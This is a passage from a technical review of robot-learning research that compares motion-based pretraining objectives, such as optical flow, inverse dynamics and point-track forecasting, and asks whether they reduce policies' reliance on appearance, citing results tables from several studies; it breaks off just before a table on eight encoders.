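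Pathak and colleagues started with about 700,000 online videos. An automatic method used optical flow to mark the pixels that moved differently from the rest of the scene, which also reduced the effect of camera motion. They discarded frames in which it marked less than 10 or more than 80 per cent of the pixels, or too many pixels near the border. They then trained AlexNet on the remaining 1.6 million frames, from 205,000 videos, to predict the marked region from one still frame. A shirt and a face differ in colour but move together, so the network cannot find the region by colour alone. The researchers expected that it would have to recognise the object and its shape instead.

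The marked regions were often badly wrong, but the network still learned from them. On three datasets with human annotations, its predictions overlapped the true objects by 24.8 per cent, compared with 13.1 per cent for the method that produced its training labels. Errors that vary at random from frame to frame tend to cancel out, so the network learned something closer to the true outlines.

Pathak and colleagues then transferred the features to object detection. The table shows average precision in per cent with all the convolutional layers frozen and with the whole network fine-tuned. The other methods learned from unlabelled images by adding colour to greyscale images or predicting how patches fit together.

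| Pretraining | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Moving regions | 40.3 | 48.6 |
| Colourisation | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| Relative position of patches | 33.2 | 49.9 |
| ImageNet labels | 52.5 | 56.5 |

Training on motion produced the best frozen features among the methods without labels, although training on ImageNet labels still worked much better. The researchers evaluated the features on recognition and did not test them on objects with new colours or textures.

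Their targets also depended partly on appearance. The method that marked the moving regions carried its labels from one frame to the next by comparing the colours and edges of small image regions.

A deeper problem is that recolouring can change the best prediction when the encoder has only one image. Suppose that people in the pretraining videos pick up 90 per cent of the red mugs and 10 per cent of the blue ones. The best guess from a still frame is then that a red mug has a 90 per cent chance of moving and a blue one 10 per cent. Recolouring a red mug blue would lower the guess to 10 per cent, even though what happened in the video is the same. The loss therefore rewards the encoder for representing colour as a shortcut for predicting movement.

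The invariance argument is much stronger for encoders that receive both frames, since they can measure the displacement instead of inferring it from one. The argument weakens if the target is future movement, because two frames show how a mug has moved but not whether someone is about to pick it up.

### Inverse dynamics compared with other objectives

In 2023, Brandfonbrener, Nachum and Bruna compared pretraining objectives for robot control more directly in *Inverse Dynamics Pretraining Learns Good Representations for Multitask Imitation*. They used six simulated datasets, with tasks that included opening doors, operating a kitchen and moving objects to a goal. For each dataset, they pretrained an encoder on demonstrations of many tasks, without task labels. They then froze the encoder and trained a small policy on up to 20 demonstrations of one task, usually a new one.

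All the encoders pretrained in this way had the same architecture. Besides inverse dynamics, the objectives were behaviour cloning, predicting the next observation from the current observation and action, and matching altered versions of the same image. Inverse dynamics was the only objective that consistently beat an encoder and policy trained from scratch on the new task. The gap was largest with few demonstrations. Pretrained ImageNet and R3M encoders did not consistently beat training from scratch either.

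When the pretraining data also included demonstrations of the test task, the policy with inverse-dynamics features performed as well as one that received the simulator's exact state. To see what the features contained, Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained probes to predict that state. Features from inverse dynamics and behaviour cloning gave the best predictions. Features from next-observation prediction fitted the training examples about as well as those from behaviour cloning but generalised much worse. The researchers conclude that these features kept the relevant information but also too much irrelevant information. Advocates of motion objectives would predict something close to this, although the probes did not measure colour or texture separately.

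A simple model explains why inverse dynamics can recover the state. Let the state be $s = \phi(o)$, and suppose that it changes according to

$$s' = A s + B a + \epsilon,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are matrices and $\epsilon$ is noise. If every action has a distinct effect, solving for the action gives

$$a = B^{+}s' - B^{+}A s - B^{+}\epsilon,$$

where $B^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $B$, which undoes its effect on the action. The action is then a linear function of the two states plus noise, so an encoder that recovers the relevant parts of the state makes the action easy to predict. To predict the next image, a network also has to learn how a state turns into pixels, which may be much harder.

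The model also explains why behaviour cloning can fail as a pretraining objective. In a one-dimensional version of the researchers' example, a robot starts at position −1 or 1, and its next position is $s' = s + a$. It moves outwards in half of the demonstrations, with $a = s$, and inwards in the other half, with $a = -s$. The encoder's input does not show which task the robot is doing. The average action is zero at either position, so under a squared-error loss the encoder can discard the position without increasing the error. Inverse dynamics predicts the action from both positions, as $s' - s$. If the robot ends at 0, it moved right from −1 or left from 1, so the encoder has to represent where it started. The experiments likewise showed a large gap between the two objectives in the datasets where the image did not reveal the task.

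The loss does not require the encoder to represent everything that matters. If the arm's pose in two images is enough to infer the command, an encoder could ignore the object the arm is reaching for. The state probes suggest that this was not a serious problem in these datasets, but scenes with more objects could be different. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also caution that their results might change with real robots and more visual variety.

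Later evidence is mixed. In Ortiz and colleagues' tests with changing backgrounds, inverse dynamics was one of the objectives that brought no overall benefit. But in the probe experiment described earlier, fine-tuning V-JEPA 2 on inverse dynamics made its features much more stable.

### The flow decoder in Leap-VLA

In *Leap-VLA*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) combine a flow target with other objectives in a robot policy. A large vision-language model processes the scene and the instruction only once every half second to two seconds. In between, a small encoder with about 23 million parameters supplies new visual information each time the policy plans its next movements. The researchers pretrain this encoder on robot video and then freeze it.

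The encoder receives two frames taken 0.2 seconds apart, stacked so that each pixel has six colour values instead of three. During pretraining, a mask hides about 49 per cent of the patches, in the same places in both frames. Three decoders then use the encoder's features to predict different things about the hidden patches. One reconstructs their pixels in both frames, another predicts the flow between the frames, and the third predicts the depth of each pixel. The reference flow comes from WAFT, an existing flow network, and the reference depth from Depth Anything V2. The flow loss is the end-point error over the set $H$ of hidden pixels:

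$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H}\big\lVert \hat f(p) - f_{\text{WAFT}}(p)\big\rVert_2.$$

Suppose a gripper carries a red mug 6 pixels to the right and the mask hides the handle in both frames. The flow decoder should predict (6, 0) for the handle and (0, 0) for the table behind it. It cannot match the handle's pixels between frames, so it has to infer the movement from the visible parts of the mug and gripper. The encoder therefore needs to represent which parts belong together. If the mug were blue, the ideal flow and depth targets would be the same, but the reconstruction target would change, so the encoder also has to encode the colour for the reconstruction decoder.

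The invariance argument therefore does not apply to this encoder as a whole. The flow loss does not penalise the encoder for losing colour, but the reconstruction loss does. Yang and colleagues intend this division, in which the encoder learns appearance from reconstruction, change from flow and distance from depth. The design does address other weaknesses of motion objectives, since the encoder can measure movement from two frames and learn about still objects from the depth target. But the flow loss does not distinguish the camera's movement from that of the objects.

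The pretraining data come from 62 robot datasets, with about 319,000 episodes and 73 million frames. Yang and colleagues report that pretraining on robot video enabled the frozen encoder to tell scenes apart. They started from a version of the encoder trained on driving videos, whose features for different robot scenes were nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92, where 1 means they point in the same direction. After pretraining on robot video, this similarity fell to 0.58, while the similarity between features from the same scene stayed at 0.99. The policy needs features that distinguish scenes, but if each scene appears with only one task, these features also make that shortcut easier to learn.

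On LIBERO-Plus, the complete policy scores lowest when the lighting or background changes (53.5 and 55.6 per cent, respectively), which Yang and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the colours and brightness of the training images. They do not report results without the flow loss, so it is unclear from these scores whether it helped or harmed. The sensitivity could come from the reconstruction loss, from the vision-language model, which also receives images, or from policy training, since behaviour cloning can use any appearance cue in the features, regardless of which objective produced it.

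A policy could still learn shortcuts from an encoder that represented no colour. In the two-bag data, the shortcut was the camera's viewpoint, which affects where everything appears and how it moves across the image. An encoder trained on flow has to represent much of that information, and a policy could use it to choose the bag.

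## Policies that act on predicted motion

A stronger form of the motion proposal gives the policy a forecast of movement to act on, not just features from an encoder trained on motion. A predictor $f$ takes the camera image $o$ and the instruction $\ell$ and forecasts how pixels or points will move. The policy $\pi$ then computes an action $a$ from the forecast and the robot's joint readings $q$:

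$$\hat m = f(o, \ell), \qquad a = \pi(\hat m, q).$$

If two scenes produce the same motion forecast, a policy that receives nothing else from the camera must act the same way in both, even if one has a striped tablecloth. The tablecloth can still affect the robot's actions if it changes the forecast. Most of the systems below give the policy other camera input as well, and their developers have hardly tested whether changes in appearance alter the forecast.

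Early systems of this kind used point tracks. Any-point trajectory modelling (ATM; Wen et al., 2023) predicts where points in the camera image will go and gives these tracks to the policy. Track2Act (Bharadhwaj et al., 2024) learned from internet videos to predict tracks and needed an image of the goal. Hung, Duisterhof and Ichnowski (2026) object in *3PoinTr* that many track-based methods depend on videos in which people imitate a robot, often by shaping their hand like a gripper.

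### From human video to robot action

3PoinTr learns from people who do a task in their own way. To set a fallen glass upright, for example, a person lifts it by the stem. The robot cannot copy this movement well, so it puts its gripper inside the glass and lifts the rim. The glass moves in much the same way in both cases, so 3PoinTr predicts only the movement of the scene.

The first step is to extract that movement from the videos. A tracking network follows a dense grid of points, and a second network estimates their depth from stereo camera images, which gives each point a path in three dimensions. A segmentation model identifies the points on the person's arm so that they can be left out.

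Next, a transformer learns to forecast these paths from the first frame alone. It takes 2,048 points, each with three coordinates and no colour, and predicts their positions at 10 to 16 later moments. The training loss is the average position error over the moments when each point is visible. This matters when someone throws away a piece of paper, because every point on the paper is hidden by the end. General Flow, an earlier method, discards any track with a hidden moment, so it learned nothing about the paper's movement. On that task, its average error for the 5 per cent of points that move most was 22.9 millimetres, compared with 8.2 for 3PoinTr.

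Hung and colleagues then freeze the predictor and train the policy on robot demonstrations. The predictor makes one forecast at the start of each attempt, and four learned queries compress the 2,048 paths into four vectors. The policy combines these vectors with the current point cloud and the gripper's state to compute a short series of movements. After the robot carries out some of them, the policy repeats the calculation with a new point cloud but the same forecast.

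Hung and colleagues report that 3PoinTr succeeded in 75 of 80 trials on four real tasks, with 50 human videos and 20 robot demonstrations of each. DP3, a policy that uses point clouds but no forecast, succeeded in 55 trials and ATM in 16. In simulation, with 20 demonstrations per task, 3PoinTr averaged 64.9 per cent, DP3 35.3 and ATM 29.1. 3PoinTr still averaged 51.5 per cent when its predictor was trained on only those 20 demonstrations. Learning to forecast therefore seems to help even without extra videos, although 3PoinTr's action network also differs from DP3's.

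Hung and colleagues call 3PoinTr's tracks "agnostic to appearance changes", but they report no test with changed textures, lighting or backgrounds. Their trials varied only the position and orientation of the objects, and they leave new environments and camera viewpoints to future work. Some robustness is likely, because a new tablecloth can affect the networks only by disturbing the estimated points. But DP3 also works from point clouds, so it should be about as robust without predicting motion. Ding and colleagues also remove appearance without predicting motion, by repainting the images. So if 3PoinTr does tolerate a new tablecloth, it is probably because it discards colour. Without colour, it could not learn to respond to a red or green stove light, and Hung and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may need colour images or text.

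### What else the policy receives

Four related systems give the policy more of the camera image. *Pixel Motion as Universal Representation for Robot Control* (Ranasinghe, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents LangToMo, whose diffusion model takes the current image, the instruction and the previous motion and forecasts the displacement of every pixel. A small transformer turns the forecast into actions, but it also receives two camera images, one from the time of the forecast and one from the present. Another version replaces this transformer with fixed geometric rules. On a real table, the rules project the gripper's predicted movement onto the tabletop, so the image affects the actions mainly through the forecast.

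FOFPred, the system in *Future Optical Flow Prediction Improves Robot Control & Video Generation* (Ranasinghe, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), combines a vision-language model with a diffusion model to forecast optical flow. Its action network receives the forecast and the robot's state. It also receives features that the vision-language model computes from the image and instruction together, so the policy still gets the image in a compressed form.

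*FlowWAM* converts flow into a colour picture so that a pretrained video generator can process it. The hue gives the direction of movement and the saturation gives the distance, up to 25 pixels. A part of the gripper that moves 10 pixels has a saturation of 0.4, and anything that doesn't move is white. The generator produces future camera frames and future flow pictures together, and the action network uses the generator's internal features for both.

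JOPAT (Guan, Zhao et al., 2026, *Point Tracking Improves World Action Models*) uses one transformer to predict future image features, the tracks of 625 points, whether each point stays visible, and the robot's actions. It bases all four predictions on two recent camera frames.

| System | What the policy receives besides predicted motion | Main video data for the predictor | Test of changed appearance |
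|---|---|---|---|
| 3PoinTr | current point cloud, gripper state | 50 human videos per real task | none |
| LangToMo | two camera images in the learned version | Open X-Embodiment, then videos of the test tasks | none with appearance changed alone |
| FOFPred | robot state, features from image and text | about 500,000 human videos, then robot videos | one unfamiliar simulated environment |
| FlowWAM | features of predicted camera frames, robot state | human videos, then robot demonstrations | random lighting and backgrounds, also used in training |
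| JOPAT | camera frames, predicted image features | simulated tasks, robot videos or general web videos | changed objects, with the same lighting and textures |

### How much of the gain comes from motion

LangToMo succeeded 53.6 per cent of the time on Meta-World, compared with 15.8 per cent for its action transformer alone, without a forecast. Forecasting clearly helped, but a forecast of future images might have helped too.

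Ranasinghe and colleagues compared the two kinds of target directly in their FOFPred work on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark that counts how many of five successive instructions a robot completes. Robots train in three environments and are tested in a fourth.

| Pretraining on human video | Average instructions completed |
|---|---|
| None | 3.91 |
| Predict future frames | 4.28 |
| Predict flow, camera motion included | 3.89 |
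| Predict flow, camera motion removed | 4.39 |

Predicting flow beat predicting frames by only 0.11, which could easily be chance. Each average covers 400 sequences, and the spread of results on the full benchmark suggests a standard error of about 0.08 for such a difference. The advantage of predicting motion was clearer on five two-armed RoboTwin tasks, where FOFPred averaged 68.6 per cent and a system that predicts frames averaged 61.8 per cent, although the systems also differ in other ways.

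Removing camera motion made a larger difference. The researchers find the projective transformation $H$ that best explains how the whole image moved, and subtract its effect from the flow at each pixel $p$:

$$f_{\text{object}}(p) = f_{\text{raw}}(p) - \big(H(p) - p\big).$$

The correction subtracts the image shift caused by camera motion from the optical flow. If a turning camera shifts the image by 8 pixels and an object moves 12 pixels in the same direction, the corrected flow is 4 pixels on the object and 0 elsewhere. Pretraining on flow gave no benefit without this correction. The correction is only approximate when the camera moves sideways, because the shift then depends on each point's distance from the camera.

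FlowWAM's gain depends heavily on how it represents the motion. In its ablation on RoboTwin, *FlowWAM* reports a success rate of 89.8 per cent with coloured flow pictures, 72.3 per cent with the raw horizontal and vertical displacements, and 69.8 per cent with numerical actions instead of flow. The raw displacements contain essentially the same motion as the pictures, so most of the 20-point advantage over numerical actions came from a format that suits the pretrained video generator, although the paper credits the flow itself.

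Guan and colleagues tested whether tracks can replace predicted images or only add to them. The table shows success rates in per cent on LIBERO's Long suite and on four real tasks.

| What JOPAT predicts besides actions | LIBERO-Long | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Image features and tracks | 96.4 | 57.5 |
| Image features only | 77.4 | 35.0 |
| Tracks only | 26.2 | 15.0 |

Guan and colleagues explain that tracks help with precise movement, while image features help the policy identify the right object. Adding motion helped, but removing appearance prediction hurt performance far more than removing the tracks. This is evidence against predicting motion alone as a way to avoid shortcuts, at least with 2D image tracks. 3PoinTr worked without predicted images, but its four real-world tasks could be told apart without instructions.

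### A shortcut in the motion predictor

A policy that acts on predicted motion is also affected by the predictor's shortcuts. In the two-bag data, the tissue bag moves in every video from the left camera, so a predictor can learn to forecast that movement whenever the input comes from that camera. The robot would then pick up the wrong bag in a swapped trial, even if its policy received only the forecast.

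3PoinTr's predictor would have to use the camera viewpoint to tell the tasks apart, because it receives no instruction and both bags are on the table in every demonstration. It describes points in the camera's coordinates, so the viewpoint would be the only consistent difference between the tasks.

LangToMo's results suggest that its predictor can also infer much of the task from the scene. In a version without pretraining or previous motion, removing the instruction lowered success from 50.2 to 39.7 per cent, and removing the image lowered it to 15.4 per cent. Ranasinghe and colleagues did not test whether the predictor identified the task from the objects, the background or the camera view.

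The best argument for moving the problem into the predictor is that a predictor can learn from much more varied data than a policy can, because it can train on videos without recorded robot actions. With only ten demonstrations per task, JOPAT succeeded 11.9 per cent of the time on LIBERO-Long without video pretraining, 48.5 per cent after pretraining on general web videos and 64.2 per cent after pretraining on robot videos. FOFPred completed more instructions after pretraining on human videos than on robot videos (4.39 against 4.04). Both results measure task learning, and neither isolates the effect of a change in appearance.

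Forecasts learned from varied videos may still transfer poorly to a new scene. The LangToMo version with geometric rules succeeded in 68.8 per cent of real trials when its predictor had trained on ten videos of each task in the same setting, and in 33.8 per cent without that training. LLaRA, which does not forecast pixel motion, fell from 65.0 to 22.5 per cent. The LangToMo results show that the forecast depends on familiar surroundings, but neither comparison measures sensitivity to appearance, because a new setting changes much more than textures and lighting.

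FlowWAM succeeded almost as often in tests with random lighting and backgrounds (92.1 per cent) as in standard scenes (92.9). But its training data contained 500 demonstrations of each task in randomised scenes and only 50 in standard ones, so the randomised tests were in-distribution. Fast-WAM, which does not use flow, scored 91.8 and 91.9 per cent on the same two tests, so the stability cannot be credited to flow. *FlowWAM* also states that pretraining on human videos helped clearly more in randomised scenes, but the gain there was only 0.8 points larger (11.3 points, against 10.5 in standard scenes).

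JOPAT averaged 66 per cent success over five tasks in a shift test that widened the range of starting positions, replaced a background object and put an unfamiliar object in front of the target. It averaged 95 per cent on the ordinary versions of the tasks. π0.5 averaged 53 per cent under the same shift, although it did better than JOPAT on three of the five tasks. Guan and colleagues cite lighting and texture as reasons to predict tracks, but the test changed neither and did not include a version of JOPAT without tracks.

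*EgoAVFlow* (2026) reports that a policy using three-dimensional flow outperformed AMPLIFY, which uses two-dimensional flow, when the camera moved. This is plausible because turning the camera changes a point's path in the image but not its path in the room. However, AMPLIFY also received artificially generated images of the robot, so the number of dimensions was not the only difference between the policies.

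### Forecast errors and missing forces

An error in the forecast can become an error in the action. For a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels, a sideways error of 10 pixels at a distance of one metre corresponds to

$$10 \times \frac{1\ \text{m}}{500} = 2\ \text{cm},$$

which is enough to miss a narrow handle. Across RoboTwin's 50 tasks, larger errors in FlowWAM's predicted flow went with lower success, with a correlation of −0.81. This is consistent with bad forecasts causing failures, but difficult tasks could also make both forecasting and acting harder.

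3PoinTr shows the opposite pattern on its four real tasks. It succeeded in all 20 trials with the glass, the task with the largest average error for the fastest-moving points (18.6 mm), and in 17 trials of folding a sock, the task with the smallest (4.7 mm). Four tasks are too few to establish a trend, but the policy can probably correct a poor forecast because it also receives the current point cloud. Systems that give their policy camera images can make similar corrections, but the policy could then rely on appearance again.

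Some errors start in the tools that produce the training targets. Hung and colleagues note that point tracking can fail on transparent or reflective objects and in shadows, so the predictor may learn wrong movements from certain materials. Hidden points also cause errors. ATM makes a new forecast at every step and loses any point the gripper covers, which helps explain why it failed all 20 trials with the paper. Training JOPAT to predict which points would disappear raised its real-robot success from 47.5 to 57.5 per cent.

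The wording of an instruction can also cause prediction errors. FOFPred sometimes forecast the wrong movement when its developers changed "moving from right to left" to "moving left". With different random starting noise, it sometimes moved the whole camera view when only the object should have moved.

Even a perfect motion forecast doesn't specify how much force to use. A full jug and an empty one can follow the same path, but the full one needs a firmer grip. JOPAT inserted a peg in only 10 per cent of trials, and versions of it without tracks or without predicted images never succeeded. Guan and colleagues suggest that such precise tasks may need better geometric calibration or a way to sense contact.

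*OmniTacTune* (2026) adds touch to a policy that otherwise nearly matches the formula at the start of this section. The base policy receives only a description of the object's flow and the robot's own state. A second policy, trained by trial and error on the real robot, uses touch to adjust the base policy's actions. The predicted flow guides both policies and supplies the reward for training the second, so a wrong prediction could also lead to wrong adjustments.

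## Whether training on video removes the reliance on appearance

Supporters of motion objectives assume that an encoder can learn to represent movement instead of appearance. Others argue that training on video adds movement to the features without removing appearance, so a policy can still learn the same shortcuts. Researchers have to measure what the main video encoders learn, because the training losses do not settle the question. VideoMAE reconstructs hidden pixels, and V-JEPA predicts features that may include colour.

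### Recognising actions without seeing movement

Researchers usually judge a video encoder by how well a small classifier can recognise actions from its features. An encoder can score well without capturing movement, because a single frame showing a piano is enough to guess "playing piano".

*Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions* (Shvetsova, Nagrani and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the action in a video clip can be identified from the visible objects alone. A vision-language model described eight frames of each clip, and a language model reduced the descriptions to lists of objects. A text model then picked the action that best matched the lists. On Kinetics-400, a set of online videos in 400 classes, it was right for 45.9 per cent of clips, compared with only 24.8 per cent when the lists contained verbs instead of objects. A classifier trained on the object lists reached 60.7 per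 cent, because it could also learn accidental correlations, such as flowers in the background of make-up videos.

Full descriptions of the middle frame gave 39.7 per cent accuracy on Kinetics-400, not far below the 48.0 per cent from descriptions of all eight frames in order. But written descriptions lose much of the movement, so this comparison does not show how much the video itself could add.

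Shvetsova and colleagues then removed every test clip that nine versions of their object-based classifier all classified correctly. This left 45 per cent of the Kinetics-400 test clips but 93 per cent of those in Something-Something V2, whose classes describe movements such as pushing something from left to right. The table shows the percentage accuracy, before and after the removal, of classifiers trained on frozen video features.

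| Encoder | Kinetics-400 | Something-Something V2 |
|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, large | 75.8 → 59.3 | 67.3 → 65.4 |
| VideoMamba | 78.4 → 59.1 | 48.7 → 45.9 |
| InternVid, base | 80.0 → 61.7 | 54.4 → 51.8 |
| All-in-one, base | 66.9 → 42.6 | 26.2 → 22.5 |

Some of the drop would occur even with an encoder that ignored objects, since clips with obvious objects may also show obvious movements. The differences between encoders are more informative. VideoMAE's accuracy on the removed Kinetics clips must have been about

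$$\frac{75.8 - 0.45 \times 59.3}{0.55} \approx 89 \text{ per cent},$$

and the same calculation gives 87 per cent for All-in-one. The two encoders were almost equal where objects gave the answer away, but 17 points apart on the other clips. Those clips are not a pure test of movement either, because a person's pose in a single frame may still reveal the action.

Concern about this bias predates the current encoders. Li and colleagues introduced the Diving48 dataset in 2018, and *Learning Discriminative Motion Features Through Detection* (2018) uses it because its design minimises bias towards particular scenes and objects. According to *Attentive Spatio-Temporal Representation Learning for Diving Classification* (2019), Diving48 has 18,404 clips in 48 classes, defined by the take-off, somersaults, twists and flight position. *Recur, Attend or Convolve?* (2021) argues that the dataset does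 not test whether a network can recognise a dive at an unfamiliar site.

Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, instead examined the units inside the networks. They made pairs of videos with the same movement in different visual styles, and pairs with the same frame content but different dynamics. They estimated how many units encode static information and how many encode dynamic information by measuring the information that a unit's responses share across each kind of pair. They define static information as whatever a single frame contains, which is broader than appearance in the sense used here because a frame also shows a mug's position and shape. A robot needs that information, so static bias in a video encoder is not always a fault.

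### Three claims about appearance

Three claims about appearance are easily confused. Appearance is decodable if a classifier can recover it from the features. It dominates the features if it affects the similarity between two clips' features more than movement does. A policy uses it if changing appearance alone changes the policy's actions.

Let $c$ be 1 for a red mug and −1 for a blue one, and let $m$ be 1 for a push to the right and −1 for a push to the left. Suppose one encoder outputs $(3c, m)$ and another outputs $(0.1c, m)$. The table gives the cosine similarity between the features of two clips, which is −1 when the features point in opposite directions.

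| Features | Same colour, opposite movement | Same movement, opposite colour |
|---|---|---|
| $(3c, m)$ | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| $(0.1c, m)$ | −0.98 | 0.98 |

The sign of the first number is enough to fully decode colour from both encoders, but colour dominates only in the first encoder. A policy that acts on $m$ alone does not use colour with either encoder. Dominance still matters because the model in the earlier linear example relied more on the larger of two correlated cues.

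Policies can also ignore decodable information, as several did after Gerigk and colleagues' task scrubbing. The debiased test sets of Shvetsova and colleagues provide evidence about what information action classifiers use, but not about what robot policies use.

### Reading a person's identity from video features

Yeh, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *TT-VidT*, tested whether video features reveal who is performing an action. They also built an encoder, TT-VidT, that separates what a scene looks like from what changes in it. It processes eight frames and represents each with 256 patch vectors, starting from the weights of DINOv3. Eight further vectors per frame, called motion tokens, collect information from that frame and the earlier ones. A decoder $D$ then has to reconstruct each later frame from the patch vectors of the first frame, $z_1$, and the later frame's motion tokens, $m_t$:

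$$\hat x_t = D(z_1, m_t), \qquad t = 2, \dots, 8.$$

If a man in a red shirt raises his arm, the decoder can get the shirt's colour from the first frame, so the motion tokens only need to encode the arm's new position, and they have little room for anything else. But the loss does not penalise them for encoding the shirt. And because the target is still an image, the tokens also have to encode a lamp coming on in the fourth frame. TT-VidT's training therefore favours encoding whatever changes after the first frame, which can include appearance as well as movement.

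For the identity test, Yeh and colleagues used a dataset with five actors. They predicted the actor in each clip from the 20 clips with the most similar features. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. A person's face and clothes are visible in any single frame, so they expect features that concentrate on motion to reveal less about identity. The table compares this result with the accuracy of trained classifiers at recognising actions in the same dataset and hand gestures in another, Jester. DisMo is an encoder trained on images with altered appearance so that its motion features contain less information about a person's identity.

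| Encoder | Actor identified (%) | Action recognised (%) | Gesture recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, one frame | 100.00 | 59.56 | 62.37 |
| DisMo | 99.56 | 89.89 | 46.95 |
| VideoMAE | 98.90 | 80.44 | 39.47 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 98.79 | 79.34 | 27.41 |
| TT-VidT | 70.99 | 74.84 | 73.25 |

These results are strong evidence that appearance remains decodable after training on video. Even TT-VidT's score is far above chance, and that score covers only the model's compact motion features, not its separate, much larger representation of the first frame. The results do not show that identity outweighs movement, because a clip's nearest neighbours can share both its actor and its action. DisMo's features identified the actor almost perfectly and also gave the best action recognition on the same dataset, so keeping identity did not prevent a classifier from recognising the action.

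The gesture scores suggest that poor features alone do not explain TT-VidT's lower identity score. But DINOv3, using only one frame, scored higher on gestures than the three video encoders other than TT-VidT, so a good score on Jester does not require motion.

Yeh and colleagues trained small versions of all the video encoders in the table on about 1.7 million clips. This makes the comparison fairer, but the results are less representative of the public models. Their VideoMAE reached 14.95 per cent on Something-Something V2, while the larger one that Shvetsova and colleagues tested reached 67.3 per cent. The public V-JEPA 2 could retain more or less identity than the small version.

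TT-VidT's advantage also required both its architecture and its training objective. In an earlier comparison that used a different decoder, TT-VidT scored 53.89 per cent on Jester. The same architecture trained with masked reconstruction scored 11.07 per cent, and an ordinary video transformer trained with TT-VidT's objective scored 19.82 per cent. So the effect of a training objective on the features can depend heavily on the network being trained.

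### Which videos an encoder treats as similar

*SemanticMoments* (Huberman, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether appearance dominates motion. It uses 250 generated sets of three videos: a reference, a video with the same motion but a different look, and a video with the same look but a different motion. An encoder succeeds if, of all the videos in the benchmark, the one with the same motion has the features closest to the reference's. A smaller test uses 40 real videos, each with 1,000 candidates. The table shows success rates in per cent.

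| Features | New background or still objects | New clothing or details | New moving subject | New viewpoint | New rendering style | Real videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 30 | 88 | 18 | 62 | 24 | 12.5 |
| VideoMAE | 90 | 98 | 64 | 78 | 66 | 17.5 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 92 | 98 | 72 | 64 | 46 | 27.5 |
| MaCLR | 56 | 78 | 68 | 38 | 10 | 2.5 |
| DINOv2 with SemanticMoments | 96 | 98 | 78 | 82 | 78 | 42.5 |

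Huberman and colleagues' results support a narrower conclusion than their claim that existing video features rely too much on appearance. V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE nearly always matched the motion when only the background or clothing changed, even though another video with the original look was available. Of the changes tested, these are the most similar to a new tablecloth. Appearance had a much larger effect when the whole image changed, for example from a photograph to a sketch. However, the generated pairs are synchronised, so an encoder could match them by the pose in each frame. The real videos lack this cue, but there are only 40 of them, and V-JEPA 2's lead over VideoMAE is four videos.

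MaCLR is relevant to the motion proposal because it was trained with optical flow as guidance. It still did worse than VideoMAE overall and found the right match for only one of the 40 real videos. These results show that flow guidance does not guarantee features dominated by motion. MaCLR's poor performance could have other causes, however, because the test did not include a version trained without flow.

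The last row of the table uses the same DINOv2 encoder as the first, without further training. The usual way to summarise a video is to average each feature over time, which mostly preserves what stays the same. SemanticMoments adds two statistics that measure change. For a feature with values $f_t$ over $T$ frames and an average of $\mu$, they are

$$\mu^{(k)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(f_t - \mu)^k, \qquad k = 2, 3.$$

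If a feature encodes a shirt's colour and stays at 5, its average is 5 and its other two statistics are zero. If a feature takes the values 0, 0, 0 and 4, its average is 1 and its other two statistics are 3 and 6. The method multiplies the second statistic by 8 and the third by 4, so the changing feature contributes 1, 24 and 24 to the summary, while the colour feature contributes 5, 0 and 0.

Combining DINOv2's frozen frame features in a different way raised its average over the five kinds of change from 44.4 to 86.4 per cent. The features therefore already contained enough information to match the movements, but appearance dominated the usual summary of them. Changing how frozen features were combined also made a large difference for the robot readouts discussed earlier.

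However, these statistics do not depend on the order of the frames. The values 4, 0, 0 and 0 give the same result as 0, 0, 0 and 4. With an image encoder such as DINOv2, the summary therefore cannot distinguish a video of a drawer being opened from the same video played backwards, though a robot needs to tell the two apart.

### Whether a classifier uses the movement

Yeh and colleagues tested whether classifiers use the direction of movement by playing videos backwards. They trained a classifier on each encoder's frozen features, then reversed the clips it had recognised correctly from pairs of opposite classes, such as moving something towards the camera and moving it away. A classifier that uses the direction of movement should switch to the opposite class, while one that relies on single frames should keep its answer, because reversing a clip leaves each frame unchanged.

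| Encoder | Switched to the opposite class (%) | Kept the original answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TT-VidT | 71.4 | 1.0 |
| VideoMAE | 38.6 | 20.9 |
| DisMo | 34.5 | 16.4 |
| DINOv3, one frame | 0.0 | 100.0 |

In the remaining cases the classifier chose some other class. With VideoMAE, about a fifth of the answers did not depend on frame order, which is good evidence that the classifier sometimes relied on static information. The researchers also ran a weaker test, mirroring clips from left to right. The DINOv3 classifier switched in 37.1 per cent of those cases despite having only one frame, probably because a single frame can show which side a hand comes from.

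None of these experiments involved a robot policy, so they cannot show which cues a policy would use. An action classifier's labels may depend on movement alone, but a policy has to choose an action for the current scene. For example, if a robot has to pick up a red cup that stands beside a blue one of the same shape, features without colour don't distinguish the two cups.

Appearance also helps models recognise actions in videos of kitchen work. On EPIC-Kitchens, where models name the verb that describes what a person is doing, VideoMAE scored 35.62 per cent and TT-VidT scored 32.54 per cent. Yeh and colleagues attribute VideoMAE's higher score to its use of objects and surroundings.

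A robot therefore needs an encoder that keeps the cup's colour and a policy that ignores the colour of the tablecloth. TT-VidT's first-frame features could supply the cup's colour, but they would also pass the tablecloth's colour to the policy.

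## Whether motion and prediction objectives make policies more robust

Only trials with a policy can show whether a pretraining objective makes robots more robust. A useful comparison changes only the objective, then tests each policy in altered scenes. Five studies from 2026 come close to this. Their training targets are future visual features, future object masks or actions. None uses motion itself, such as optical flow or point tracks, as the target, and developers of policies that act on predicted motion have done little testing under changes in appearance. The evidence on whether motion objectives make policies more robust is therefore indirect.

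### Eight encoders in the same policy

V-JEPA Policy contains a predictor that learns to forecast the features of future frames, and an action network that uses the predictor's internal state. Zhang and colleagues tested eight frozen encoders in this design. For each one, they trained the predictor and the action network from scratch on the same LIBERO demonstrations, with the same number of updates. They also adjusted image size and frame sampling so that every encoder supplied the same number of feature vectors. The table shows percentage success rates on LIBERO, on LIBERO-Plus overall and on each of its seven axes.

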